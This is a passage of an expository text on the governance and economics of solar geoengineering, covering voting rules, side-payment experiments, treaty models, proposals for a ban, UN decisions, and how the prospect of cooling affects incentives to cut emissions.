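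*SRM on the Table* (Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2023) models exclusive coalitions that decide on emissions as well as cooling, and finds that geoengineering can give countries a reason to cooperate.

### Voting on the temperature

Weitzman proposed a voting rule as a remedy for free driving. Every country would vote, and any increase in cooling would need a large majority, while a minority could order a reduction. The size of the majority follows from how much worse too much cooling is than too little.

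Suppose each degree of cooling beyond what a voter wants costs that voter a, and each degree short of it costs b. A share s of voters want more cooling than they have now. If the programme grows by a tiny amount, each of those voters gains in proportion to b, and everyone else loses in proportion to a. The increase is worth making if

s × b > (1 − s) × a

which rearranges to

s > a/(a + b)

The required majority should be a/(a + b), where a is how bad too much cooling is and b is how bad too little is. Weitzman counted too much cooling as three times as bad as too little, which gives a majority of three-quarters. If the two were equally bad, it would be one-half. A more cautious designer might choose four-fifths, and a less cautious one two-thirds.

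The rule can be applied to the three equal countries that want 1°C, 2°C and 3°C of cooling.

| Proposed increase | Votes in favour | If three-quarters must agree | If half must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| From none to 1°C | 3 of 3 | Passes | Passes |
| From 1°C to 2°C | 2 of 3 | Fails | Passes |
| From 2°C to 3°C | 1 of 3 | Fails | Fails |

Cooling stops at 1°C under the first rule and 2°C under the second. Those amounts have the lowest total loss in the earlier table for these countries, where the free driver chose 3°C. If the free driver had already imposed 3°C, a quarter of the votes would be enough to reduce it, and the other two countries could bring it down to 1°C.

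The rule also gives voters little reason to lie. A country that wants 3°C of cooling gains nothing by pretending to want 10°C, because its vote records only whether it wants more or less. A treaty that set cooling at the average of what members said they wanted would reward exaggeration. Because cooling is cheap, countries could also vote on the amount without first agreeing how to divide a huge bill, which is where emissions talks tend to stall.

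The proof depends on every voter having the same a and b. If a few countries faced ruin from a failed monsoon while the rest gained only a little comfort, a vote count would not reflect how much more those few had at stake. The model also leaves out time. A quarter of voters could cause a termination shock by ending a large programme suddenly, so a real version would need a limit on how fast the programme could be reduced.

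The free driver would be the first to refuse, because in the example its loss rises from 0 to 2 when it accepts the vote. Weitzman suggested weighting votes by population, which would also put off some powerful countries. India and China each have a little over a sixth of the world's people, so together they could block any increase or force a reduction. The United States has about 4 per cent and Russia less than 2 per cent. The United States could deploy the technology alone, but under this system it would give control to an assembly in which it had few votes.

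Weitzman imagined an executive body that would penalise countries for ignoring the result of the vote, but he accepted that international votes have rarely been binding. He admitted he had no good answer to why countries would agree to such a limit on their sovereignty. His best suggestion was to set the required majority early, before governments knew which side of the argument they would be on. Few governments have worked out how much cooling they would want, so this may still be possible, but it will become harder as climate models improve.

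### Paying the free driver to stop earlier

Countries harmed by too much cooling could pay the free driver to do less. In the example that introduces the free driver's game, A's payoff is −1.69 if it acts alone and −1.95 under a shared programme, while B's rises from −3.06 to −1.40. If B paid A between 0.26 and 1.66 units to join the programme, both would be better off than if A acted alone.

Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested whether people would find such deals. They compared the cooling-only sessions from the earlier Bologna experiment with eight new sessions in which teams could pay each other. The sessions involved 264 students in all. The other rules stayed the same. Each team paid 4 tokens for each unit it produced and lost 10 for each unit by which the group's total missed its ideal.

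Without payments, the two teams in each group of six that want a total of 10 should produce 5 units each. To bring the total down to 6, the best amount for the group, each would have to cut its production to 3. That would save it 8 tokens but cost it 40, so each would need at least 32 in compensation, or 64 for the two together. Each of the other four teams would gain 40 from the lower total. One of them would lose by paying the 64 alone, but any two could split it and both still gain.

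The four potential payers therefore face their own free-rider problem. All four benefit from the lower total, but each would rather let two others pay for it.

The researchers tried two ways of arranging payments, with a computer enforcing every deal. In the first, any team could offer any other team up to 150 tokens to produce a particular amount. In the second, only the teams that wanted 2 or 6 could make offers, and they chose from a short menu of payments and targets. The two free drivers split the money equally, but only if both cut their production as asked.

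| Groups of six teams | No payments | Open offers | Fixed menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total production (best: 6) | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Earnings as a share of the best possible | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Rounds with at least one payment | None | 68% | 28% |

Open offers made no statistically detectable difference to production or earnings. The fixed menu helped, but it closed less than half of the gap between the free drivers' total and the best total.

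In groups of six, at least one team made an offer in 97 per cent of rounds with open offers and 87 per cent of rounds with the fixed menu. But with open offers, teams often failed to coordinate. When the free drivers received two or more offers in a round, every offer went to the same free driver in 36 per cent of cases. The other free driver then had no reason to cut back, and would even have gained by producing more to make up the difference.

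Many offers were also too low. In the rounds that teams played in pairs, where there was nobody else to coordinate with, only 28 per cent of open offers to the free driver would have left it at least as well off as before, compared with 79 per cent of offers from the fixed menu. Free drivers also turned down some offers that would have benefited them, accepting 58 per cent of such open offers and 82 per cent of those from the menu.

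Confusion does not seem to explain these failures. Ghidoni and colleagues read the chat between partners deciding on offers, and found signs of confusion in only 7 per cent of messages with open offers and 3 per cent with the menu. About a third of the messages were about how useless offers were. In one extra session, the researchers gave pairs 15 more rounds to practise making open offers, and the free drivers still got their way.

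Governments would have one big advantage over the students, who could not talk to other teams, because diplomats could negotiate who would pay whom and how much. In most other respects, cooperation was easier in the laboratory than it would be between governments. Every team knew exactly what the others wanted, and nobody could take the money and break the deal. A real free driver could exaggerate how much cooling it planned to raise its price, and other countries might announce programmes they never meant to build. Voters in a country that had suffered a drought might also object to paying the government they blamed for it.

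The best way to enforce such a deal would probably be to pay in yearly instalments, each after satellites and aircraft had confirmed the dose, so that the payers could stop paying as soon as the free driver stopped complying. The fixed menu's modest success suggests that it would also help to negotiate as blocs and make the same few offers to every country able to deploy.

### Treaties that rest on the threat of a clash

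The threat of a climate clash holds treaties together in both Lehmann's model and Heyen and colleagues' model. A numerical example shows how strong that threat is.

A hot country wants the planet 2°C cooler and a cold country wants it 1°C warmer. Each country's loss is the square of the gap between the actual temperature and the one it wants, plus the squares of both countries' interventions, which represent the risk of unexpected harm. In a clash, the hot country cools by 1.67°C and the cold one warms by 1.33°C, for a net cooling of 0.33°C. Under the most stable treaty, each country cools by 0.17°C, which produces the same temperature with a ninth of the total effort.

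| Outcome | Hot country's loss | Cold country's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clash | 7.33 | 6.33 |
| Both keep to the treaty | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| This country cheats while the other complies | 1.71 | 0.71 |

Either country would gain about 1.1 units by cheating for one period, but the treaty would then collapse and the cheater would lose 4.5 units in every later period. Any government therefore does better by keeping to the treaty if it values the next period at least a fifth as much as the present one.

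Lehmann found that this threshold does not depend on how far apart the two countries' preferences are, because wider disagreement makes cheating more tempting but makes the clash that follows worse in the same proportion.

Slow detection would weaken the treaty. If each period is a year and cheating took ten years to expose, the treaty would hold only if a government valued each year at least about 85 per cent as much as the one before. Most governments use a higher figure in their planning, but a leader facing an election might not. The cheating in the example would be hard to hide for ten years, because the hot country would be cooling by more than five times what it had promised. A smaller excess would be easier to hide but also less worthwhile.

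The punishment is a greater weakness, because the innocent country would also lose 4.5 units a period in a return to the clash, and so would be tempted to forgive the cheat and sign a new treaty. A government that expected forgiveness would have less to fear from cheating. The treaty also requires the cold country to help cool a planet it would prefer warmer, which its voters might find hard to understand.

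The free driver would refuse this treaty as long as its rivals had no way to warm the planet, and none of them currently has one. Sanctions could replace counter-geoengineering, since Lehmann treats them as another way for a country to resist cooling, but they would have to hurt the free driver about as much as a clash would.

Lehmann also raises a more speculative problem. Governments now consider solar geoengineering so risky that none is attempting it on a large scale. As research reduces the perceived risk, they may go through a period when they are willing to intervene but still so cautious that the threat of a clash would not hold a treaty together well.

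### A ban

Supporters of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement want governments to rule out any solar geoengineering programme, including a shared one. Their campaign began in January 2022 with an open letter and an article in the journal *WIREs Climate Change*. They ask governments to make five commitments: no public money for developing the technology, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment and no support for it in international institutions.

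They argue that the risks are unacceptable and that planetary-scale deployment "cannot be fairly and effectively governed" by existing institutions. The designs above give some support to the second claim. An exclusive coalition is unfair to those outside it, and Weitzman's assembly is fairer but has no obvious way to recruit the countries that matter most.

The usual objection to a ban is that it binds only the countries that sign it. In the model with three countries that want 1°C, 2°C and 3°C, a ban signed by the first two changes nothing, because the third still sets the temperature at 3°C. The two signatories might even be less able to respond if they had also given up the research that would help them detect a programme, predict its effects or take it over safely.

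This objection applies most strongly to the United States and China, which could each build and protect a programme without help. It is much weaker for a country such as India. If every country with a leading engine maker joined the ban, India would find it very hard to deploy, whether or not it had signed. Who signs therefore matters more than how many do. A hundred countries that could never have built a fleet would restrain nobody directly by signing, although their signatures might make a programme more embarrassing for a government that cared about its reputation.

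A ban on development would also take effect much earlier than a ban on deployment, and a government would find it easier to give up a technology that did not yet exist than one it had just developed. Supporters can point to the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which even the countries that refused to join eventually followed, though only after many more tests.

If a ban worked, the world would lose any good a careful programme could have done. In Meier and Traeger's simulation, for instance, nearly every region prefers China's excessive cooling to none. Supporters of a ban would reply that such models leave out the worst risks.

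### What governments have agreed so far

The closest thing to a ban comes from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting nature that almost every country has joined. Its members began making cautious decisions on geoengineering in 2008, and in 2010 they endorsed what the International Science Council calls a nonbinding "moratorium", with an exception for small-scale research. The United States has never joined the convention, so even a binding moratorium would not apply to one of the two countries best able to deploy alone.

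The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have acknowledged the gaps, noting in a later decision that existing duties, such as assessing a project's environmental impact, would still be "an incomplete basis for global regulation". At their 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, they reaffirmed their earlier decisions, according to *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (Hassan, 2024). They adopted nearly 50 decisions when they met again in Yerevan in October 2026, but geoengineering was not among the scientific topics that the convention's secretariat highlighted in *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

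Some of the best evidence that the moratorium is weak comes from the ETC Group, which campaigns for a ban on geoengineering. It complains that a growing number of solar and marine projects are defying the moratorium.

Another set of rules, the London Convention and Protocol, regulates dumping in the ocean. In 2023 its members announced that they intended to regulate four more kinds of marine geoengineering. Two of them, brightening clouds over the sea and putting reflective material in the water, would reflect sunlight (ETC Group, 2024), but neither is SAI.

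Governments have twice tried to go further at the United Nations Environment Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. In 2019 they debated a Swiss-led proposal to assess geoengineering technologies. The talks broke down, and press reports named the United States and Saudi Arabia as the main opponents.

Switzerland tried again in Nairobi in 2024, proposing an expert panel on the "risks and opportunities" of solar geoengineering. This time the opposition came from African and Pacific island countries, Mexico and Colombia, as The Verge reported in *Solar geoengineering international rules stalemate*. Opponents saw the panel as a disguised attempt to make the technology respectable. Some countries wanted a complete ban instead, but that failed too.

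The free-driver models don't easily explain the opposition in 2024. Most estimates show African countries gaining from cooling, yet their governments helped to block even a study of solar geoengineering. They may distrust the countries that would run a programme too much to accept the cooling, or fear that it would give rich countries an excuse to keep polluting.

The Assembly normally decides by consensus, so a determined minority can stop almost anything. Weitzman's rule would also let a minority block a programme, but a failed vote under that rule would lead to less cooling. When the Assembly fails to agree, it adopts no rule, and a country that wants to cool the planet remains as free to do so as before.

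At the end of 2026, no treaty set out who could decide on a global programme or how. ENMOD prohibits only hostile uses. Of the designs described here, only an exclusive coalition would not need a new agreement among most of the world's governments, so it is the most likely to appear if a few powerful countries decide they want cooling.

### Whether precaution means research or non-use

The UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision. The draft acknowledged that warming would probably pass 1.5°C within a few years. Some people see that as a reason to consider solar geoengineering to limit peak warming.

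Two days later, a group of legal, social and natural scientists led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh argued that international law points the other way. Their article appeared in the journal *Earth System Governance*, and the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) sets out the argument:

1. International law requires states to take care that activities under their control do not cause serious harm, and recent advisory opinions from international courts confirm that this duty includes precaution.
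2. Precaution normally means holding back an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable.
3. Only deployment at full scale could show what solar geoengineering would do to the climate and to ecosystems.
4. Gathering that evidence would therefore impose the very risks it was meant to assess.
5. So states should not develop the technology, test it outdoors or deploy it, although ordinary climate research could continue.

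The group also rejects the idea that cooling could help countries meet the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal. It reads the goal as requiring little or no overshoot, so countries that used particles to mask a large overshoot would still miss the goal.

In a working paper published in May 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme found that solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change, but presented continued research under globally coordinated oversight as prudent. Others argue that rejecting the technology too soon could be as dangerous as using it too soon. They can cite the 1992 UN climate convention, under which countries should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action against serious climate damage. That clause may not cover solar geoengineering, because it was written with measures such as emissions cuts in mind.

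The third step is the weakest part of the Amsterdam argument. It is persuasive about monsoons and other regional effects, which would take decades of large-scale cooling to measure, but less so about how droplets grow, how a solid particle affects ozone or whether a nozzle works at 20 km. Researchers could answer those questions with small releases that pose little risk to the climate. A government could also start with a very small programme and stop if something went wrong, though it would learn little about regional rainfall.

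Supporters of non-use oppose small experiments for a different reason. They argue that each success would make the next step easier to justify. This is a political judgement rather than a finding about physical risk, and the legal case is weaker if it depends on this argument. Since 2010, members of the biodiversity convention have taken a position between the two sides, opposing large projects while leaving room for small-scale research.

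## How the prospect of cooling changes the incentive to cut emissions

Many supporters of a ban on solar geoengineering worry about its effect on emissions as well as on the climate. If voters and governments expect aircraft to hold down the temperature, they may see less reason to pay for cleaner power stations, cars and farms. Researchers call this moral hazard, and it could start decades before anyone releases particles into the atmosphere. Cutting emissions somewhat less might be a reasonable response to a cheaper way of limiting damage, so the harmful part of any reduction in effort needs a careful definition.

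### When cutting less makes sense

Suppose an economy emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and cutting q tonnes costs q² dollars. The tenth tonne then costs about $20 to cut and the fiftieth about $100. If each tonne emitted does $100 of damage, the economy should cut 50 tonnes, because cutting the 51st would cost $101, more than the damage it would prevent.

Now suppose cooling would reduce the damage to $60 a tonne. Some damage remains because cooling does not stop ocean acidification and has side effects. The best level of cuts then falls to 30 tonnes. The table adds the cost of the cuts to the damage from the remaining emissions and leaves out the cost of cooling.

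| Tonnes cut | Total cost if cooling arrives | Total cost if it never comes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5,500 | $7,500 |
| 40 | $5,200 | $7,600 |
| 30 | $5,100 | $7,900 |
| 10 | $5,500 | $9,100 |

If cooling arrives, cutting 30 tonnes instead of 50 leaves the economy $400 better off. Cutting only 10 cancels that gain, because the economy then emits tonnes that do $60 of damage each, when some would have cost as little as $20 to cut. If cooling never arrives, cutting 10 tonnes leaves the economy $1,600 worse off than cutting 50. A government that thinks cooling has an even chance of arriving should count each tonne as $80 of damage and cut 40 tonnes.

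Moral hazard does harm when cuts fall by more than the cooling justifies, or when they fall in reliance on cooling that never comes.

Governments also cut emissions too little to begin with, so the fact that cooling can justify smaller cuts in theory is a poor reason for them to cut even less. Suppose the prospect of cooling lowers the best level of cuts from 50 tonnes to 30, but free riding means that the economy cuts only 20 today. Any fall from 20 would be harmful, even if the cooling worked exactly as promised.

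### Whether "moral hazard" is the right name

In insurance, moral hazard arises when cover makes people less careful and the insurer pays for it. A driver insured against theft may stop locking the car, for example, and the insurer can't easily find out. Solar geoengineering has no insurer, so if the whole world cut emissions less because it had found a cheaper way to limit the damage, it would bear the consequences itself, and economists would normally call this substitution rather than moral hazard.

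For this reason, McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2023), in *International Climate Agreements under The Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, consider "crowding out" a more accurate term. "Moral hazard" fits better when one country's weaker effort to cut emissions harms another. For example, a rich country might keep emitting because it expects India to do the cooling, and that cooling might reduce rainfall in a third country.

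The complaint can also apply to almost any partial remedy. Gernot Wagner's *Geoengineering* notes that even a comprehensive carbon price would "merely" lower emissions and not address many other environmental and social problems. In *Green Moral Hazards*, Wagner and Zizzamia examine similar arguments about technological fixes through American history. They conclude that dismissing geoengineering on these grounds is often unproductive, and that its opponents should use the debate to draw more attention to climate change itself.

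### How a neighbour's reaction changes the sums

A country deciding how much to cut emissions also has to consider how others will respond. In *Mitigation and the Geoengineering Threat*, Moreno-Cruz (2015) models countries that choose their emissions cuts first and their cooling later, so the size of the cuts affects how much cooling they then provide. This can weaken or strengthen the incentive to cut, depending on the countries involved.

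Suppose an emissions cut would spare a country $10 of damage from warming. If the country doesn't make the cut, its neighbour will respond to the extra warming with a little more cooling.

- If the two countries want similar temperatures, the extra cooling helps both of them. Say it is worth $4 to the country that skipped the cut. Skipping now costs that country only $6, so it would no longer make a cut that cost $8.
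- If the countries want different temperatures, the neighbour's extra cooling may do harm. Say it costs the first country $4. Skipping the cut now costs $14, so the country would make a cut that cost $13, which it would have refused before.

Moreno-Cruz finds that the prospect of geoengineering gives similar countries a stronger incentive to free ride on each other's cuts, but can lead dissimilar countries to cut more than is efficient. In the example, the country pays $13 for a cut partly to stop its neighbour from cooling, which the neighbour could have agreed not to do. Larger cuts therefore do not necessarily mean that the threat of cooling has done good.

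Urpelainen (2012), in *Geoengineering and global warming*, likewise finds that countries may reduce emissions now to prevent a harmful geoengineering race in the future.

### A treaty held together by fear of cooling

Millard-Ball (2012) makes the most optimistic version of this argument in *The Tuvalu Syndrome*. The title refers to Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific island state that faces extreme damage from climate change. A country in that position might want to cool the planet whatever the side effects elsewhere. Millard-Ball argues that a credible threat to do so could strengthen emissions cuts and even lead to a climate treaty that every country joins and none wants to leave.

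In *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, Finus and Furini rework the model and find that the threat must be harmful enough but not too harmful. A small example based on their equations shows why.

In a simple model, five identical countries each decide how much to cut emissions. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. If total cuts fall short of 30 units, every country would like to cool the planet, and one chosen at random does so. Its cooling harms each of the other four countries by H.

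If nobody could cool the planet, the largest lasting treaty would have three members, and the five countries would cut emissions by 11 units in total. With cooling possible, all five could join a treaty and cut 6 units each. Their cuts would total the 30 units needed to remove the motive for cooling, and each country would get a payoff of 30 − 18 = 12.

Suppose one country leaves, and the other four give up on preventing the cooling. The leaver saves on emissions cuts but risks suffering from another country's cooling. Its expected payoff is 16.56 − 0.8H. It does better by staying if H is more than 5.7.

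But if H is above 10.5, the other four countries would rather cut 7.3 units each than accept the cooling. The country that left then gets almost all the benefit at very little cost, and its payoff rises from 12 to about 29.7.

| Harm to each other country (H) | What happens to a treaty of all five |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Members would rather accept the cooling than cut enough to prevent it |
| 2.5 to 5.7 | Members would like to prevent the cooling, but each gains by leaving |
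| 5.7 to 10.5 | The treaty lasts, because leaving would bring on the cooling |
| Above 10.5 | The treaty fails, because the others would prevent the cooling anyway |

Millard-Ball's analysis includes the condition that the harm must be large enough but omits the upper limit. According to Finus and Furini, he also calculated the gain from leaving as if the remaining members would keep making the same cuts.

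Above the upper limit, a smaller treaty can still last and prevent the cooling. In the example, a treaty of four countries does so when H is between about 11.7 and 31. Finus and Furini reach the same broad conclusions for countries that deal with each other repeatedly.

When the threat of cooling works in this model, total cuts rise from 11 to 30, and every country is better off than it would be if cooling were impossible. But the model makes this outcome easier to reach by treating cooling as all or nothing. Once cuts reach 30, no country wants any cooling.

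### When countries disagree about the amount

McEvoy and colleagues drop the all-or-nothing assumption and let the free driver choose how much to cool. In their model, every country wants less cooling as total emissions cuts rise, but some countries always want more cooling than others.

Let P be the amount of cooling a country wants and M the larger amount the free driver provides. The country gains g from each unit of cooling up to P and loses h from each unit beyond it. The free driver's programme is therefore worth

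gP − h(M − P)

to that country. Extra emissions cuts shrink P and M in the same proportion, so they also shrink this total, whether it is a gain or a loss. A country that benefits from the cooling has less reason to cut than before, and one that suffers from it has more. The total is negative, and the country cuts more, if

P/M < h/(g + h)

If too much cooling is as bad as too little, the prospect of cooling leads a country to cut emissions more when it wants less than half the cooling the free driver provides. If too much is three times as bad, as Weitzman assumed, the threshold is three-quarters. The free driver itself always cuts less, because it gets exactly the cooling it wants.

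For the world as a whole, the same test applies to the average country. In the earlier example with three countries that want 1°C, 2°C and 3°C of cooling, the average is two-thirds of what the free driver wants. Total emissions cuts therefore rise with Weitzman's weights, under which the free driver leaves the three countries worse off than no cooling would, and fall with equal weights, under which it leaves them better off. In this model, the threat of cooling increases total cuts only when the cooling would do more harm than good.

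McEvoy and colleagues also ask which climate treaties would last if they covered only emissions and left each country free to cool the planet. Countries are still tempted to leave and free ride, but a country that fears the cooling also has what they call an "anti-driver" incentive to join and cut emissions more, so that the free driver cools less. They work through two examples with five countries.

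In the "evenly spread" example, the countries want anywhere from little cooling to a lot, and too much cooling is as bad as too little. In the "one outlier" example, four countries want very little cooling, the fifth wants six times as much, and too much is five and a half times as bad as too little.

| | Cooling impossible | Evenly spread | One outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cuts without a treaty | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
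| Members of the lasting treaty | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total cuts with that treaty | 2.2 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Combined payoff with that treaty | 1.62 | 1.42 to 1.49 | 1.54 |

With one outlier, a treaty of three countries brings total cuts close to 5, the best amount if cooling were impossible. But the combined payoff is still slightly lower than it would be in a world without geoengineering. The three members make most of the cuts to protect themselves and do worst of all, with a payoff of about −0.07 each, compared with 0.26 for treaty members when cooling is impossible. They join because they would get −0.50 without the treaty.

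McEvoy and colleagues say they lack the information to justify such a large penalty for too much cooling, and they present the example as a possibility. Other examples they tried produced lasting treaties with more than three members.

### Why the models disagree

Emmerling and Tavoni (2018) attribute the academic dispute over whether geoengineering could replace emissions cuts mostly to differences in assumptions. The strategic models also disagree mostly because their assumptions differ. In these models, the prospect of cooling reduces emissions cuts if all countries want about the same amount of it, but can increase them if one country's cooling would seriously harm the others. The evidence on what each country wants is too weak to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

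The threat effect also depends on the free driver responding to other countries' emissions cuts, but a single country's cuts would give it little to respond to. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so a country that emitted a billion tonnes a year and stopped completely for 20 years would avoid only about 0.01°C of warming. It would spend a great deal to barely change how much cooling the free driver wanted. A large group of countries could do much more, but it would first have to overcome its own free-rider problem.

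Emissions cuts also could not remove a motive for cooling that already exists. Ending all emissions would roughly stop further warming but would not bring the temperature down for a very long time. If a hot country already wanted a degree of cooling, its neighbours could cut emissions to keep it from wanting more, but it would still want that degree. The models in which cuts prevent cooling altogether are therefore most relevant to countries that would consider cooling only after much more warming. Preventing cooling this way also requires countries to coordinate their cuts, whereas a government can respond to the prospect of cooling by cutting less on its own. This crowding out of emissions cuts therefore seems the more likely result, unless many countries come to see a particular cooling programme as a serious danger.

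### Leaving the choice to the next generation

The people who decide how much to emit today will mostly not be the ones who decide whether to cool the planet later. *Climate Engineering Economics* (Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Ricke, 2016), a review of the field, discusses fairness between generations alongside the effect of cooling on the best carbon price. Moral hazard between generations comes closest to the term's meaning in insurance, because one generation saves money and another bears the risk.

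Suppose today's generation would lose 50 units by cutting emissions, and the cuts would spare the next generation 80 units of damage. The next generation could instead cool the planet, and its total loss from side effects and remaining damage would then be 40 units. If today's generation accepts that estimate, it might skip the cuts and hand over the cooling technology even if it cares about the next generation, because the loss from cooling is smaller than the loss from cutting emissions.

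But the two generations might disagree about the loss from cooling. If people today believe the true loss would be 70, and expect their successors to underestimate it, they have reason to make the cuts so that their successors won't be tempted to use cooling. This is the threat effect again, with a later generation in place of a foreign free driver.

Today's generation could also refuse to develop the technology. That would protect its successors from a mistake, but if it also failed to cut emissions, they would face the full 80 units of damage with one fewer way to reduce it. Countries can bargain with a free driver or threaten it, but people who are not yet born can't offer today's generation anything in exchange for larger cuts.

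### What cooling does to the best carbon price

In *The Geoengineering Put*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) use a model of the world economy to estimate how far emissions policy should relax if cooling is expected. A put option is a financial contract that limits its owner's losses if a price falls, and they argue that cooling would similarly limit losses from climate change.

The researchers model a world government that sets a carbon tax equal to all the future harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They compare a world without geoengineering, one where cooling is certain to continue once it starts, and one where it has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of ending for good. The cooling holds warming at 2°C. It starts when warming would otherwise pass that level, because a vulnerable country can then credibly threaten to act.

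That point comes when carbon dioxide reaches 512 parts per million (ppm), compared with about 427 today. Somebody may invent cheap fusion power or cheap large-scale carbon removal before or after then. The researchers set the average waits for these at 40 and 50 years, respectively.

Without geoengineering, the best emissions tax is about $70 a tonne today and $121 at 600 ppm. If cooling is certain to continue, the tax at 600 ppm falls to $33. The risk of an interruption raises the tax again, because each extra tonne emitted adds to the warming that would return if cooling stopped. Above about 665 ppm, the best tax is higher with geoengineering than without it.

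When the cooling begins, the best carbon tax is 45 per cent lower than in a world without geoengineering. Today it is only about 3 per cent lower, or a little over $2 a tonne, because cooling is still far off and a breakthrough may come first. Hartzmark and Shue suggest that the prospect of cooling could help explain why real carbon taxes are so low, but a difference of $2 would explain very little, because most of the world's emissions face no carbon price or one far below $70. An earlier start to cooling, under a programme that held warming at 1.5°C, would lower today's best tax by about 29 per cent.

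Although Hartzmark and Shue call the lower tax moral hazard, it is the tax a well-informed world government would choose given the cooling it expected. It therefore corresponds to the sensible fall from 50 tonnes to 30 in the earlier example. The model doesn't estimate how much further real governments might relax their efforts to cut emissions.

The lower tax does, however, delay clean technology, because inventors earn less from it when emitting is cheap. The average wait for carbon removal rises from 49 years to 50. The prospect of cooling also makes fossil fuel companies worth 6.5 per cent more today.

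Overall, the option of cooling makes people slightly better off, by the equivalent of 0.015 per cent of consumption, or roughly $15 billion a year in an economy of $100 trillion. The gain more than doubles if governments charge only half the ideal carbon tax, because cooling then has more damage to prevent. It turns into a small loss if a typical programme lasts only 25 years and an interruption does serious damage even when the cooling has masked little warming.

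The model leaves out any harm the cooling does while it is running, such as disrupted rainfall, and that harm could easily outweigh these small gains. It also assumes that 3°C of warming would reduce output by about 4 per cent, far less than Bilal and Känzig's estimates imply, so it may understate the benefits too.

### More warming to mask

Weaker emissions cuts would also increase the potential damage from any conflict over the cooling. Hartzmark and Shue call the masked warming "ecological debt", which grows as long as emissions exceed removals. The table shows how much permanent damage they assume stopping the cooling would do to the economy's productivity, on top of the ordinary damage from the returning heat.

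| Carbon dioxide | Warming masked | Permanent loss if cooling stops |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ppm | 0.5°C | 1% |
| 700 ppm | 1.0°C | 5% |
| 800 ppm | 1.5°C | 12.5% |

The researchers chose the 12.5 per cent figure themselves and consider it pessimistic. They also assume that the heat returns at once and that nobody ever restarts the cooling, whereas Parker and Irvine expect a slower rebound and strong efforts to resume. But fast warming may do more damage than the same amount of slow warming. Luhn reports on a study that accounts for the speed of warming as well as the total in *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher* (New Scientist).

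Whatever the exact losses, a country that cut emissions less because it expected cooling would make a later halt to the cooling more dangerous. It would also give more leverage to anyone able to threaten a halt.

Some researchers therefore want to tie cooling to emissions policy from the start. Parker and Irvine describe proposals to limit cooling to an amount that could be stopped without a dangerous rebound in temperature, or to allow it only alongside aggressive emissions cuts. Another proposal would require an "exit plan" based on large-scale carbon removal and include the cost of that removal in the cost of cooling, which would make cooling look much more expensive.

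Ending the cooling would also take a long time. Hartzmark and Shue assume that a breakthrough would let the world remove 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which would lower the concentration by about 1.9 ppm a year. Even with no new emissions, it would take about 46 years to go from 600 ppm back to 512, where the cooling could end. If the cooling had a 0.5 per cent chance of stopping each year, the chance of it stopping before then would be about one in five.

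In *Cooling the Planet on Credit*, an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Hartzmark and Shue write that a cooling programme has to stay stable until a technological breakthrough arrives. Even a breakthrough in carbon removal might not be enough to let the world stop cooling. In their model, cheap removal lowers the carbon tax, which encourages new emissions. Unless clean energy is also cheap, those emissions cancel out the removal at about 644 ppm, and the world has to keep cooling.

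## What experiments and surveys show about emissions cuts

Model results differ on whether the prospect of cooling would weaken or strengthen emissions cuts, so researchers have tested how people react to it. Some told individuals about solar geoengineering and measured whether they became less willing to support or pay for emissions cuts. Others ran games in which players could pay to prevent damage or rely on a cheap technical fix. In most of these tests, people did not reduce their support for emissions cuts or their spending on prevention, and in several they increased it. But nearly all the participants were students or members of the public, while governments and companies make the decisions that matter most for emissions.

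Many people find the idea of moral hazard plausible. In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, Corner and Pidgeon (2014) had each person in a representative sample of the British public read an argument either that geoengineering posed a moral hazard or that it did not. Participants found the first argument more convincing. This shows what people believe about moral hazard, which may differ from how they would behave themselves.

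### Telling people about cooling

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, measured real spending by giving each of 658 German internet users €10 to keep or spend on carbon offsets. Each €1 offset paid a climate project to prevent 50 kg of carbon dioxide emissions. Before deciding, everyone read about climate change. One group also read about SAI, including its benefits and risks. Another read extra material on future warming, to check whether a longer text alone affected spending.

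| What participants read | Participants | Average offsets bought |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change only | 243 | 4.00 |
| Climate change and SAI | 211 | 4.59 |
| Climate change in more detail | 204 | 4.22 |

The differences between these averages were not statistically significant. But after adjusting for education, attitudes and other characteristics, the researchers found that people who had read about SAI bought about 0.8 more offsets than the first group, a statistically significant difference.

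Two problems weaken the adjusted result. The researchers asked about attitudes after participants had read the texts, so the texts could have influenced the answers. They also dropped almost half of the people who completed the study, mostly for finishing too quickly to have read carefully. But even the unadjusted averages make a large fall in spending unlikely. Their published margins of error imply that the effect of reading about SAI was between a fall of 0.1 and a rise of 1.3 in the number of offsets purchased.

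Merk and colleagues also looked at why people who read about SAI might have bought more offsets. Of these participants, 42 per cent said that reading about it made them more alarmed about climate change, and 3 per cent said it made them less alarmed. But participants whose level of alarm had not changed also bought more offsets. The researchers suggest that people saw SAI as a threat and bought offsets to make its use less likely.

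That explanation fits only some of the results, because participants who had no objection to laboratory research on SAI also bought more offsets. One offset prevents only about a trillionth of the world's annual emissions, so nobody could reasonably expect to stop a cooling programme by buying a few. Some people may have bought them to express disapproval. Participants who thought SAI would work had the most reason to buy fewer offsets, but they did not.

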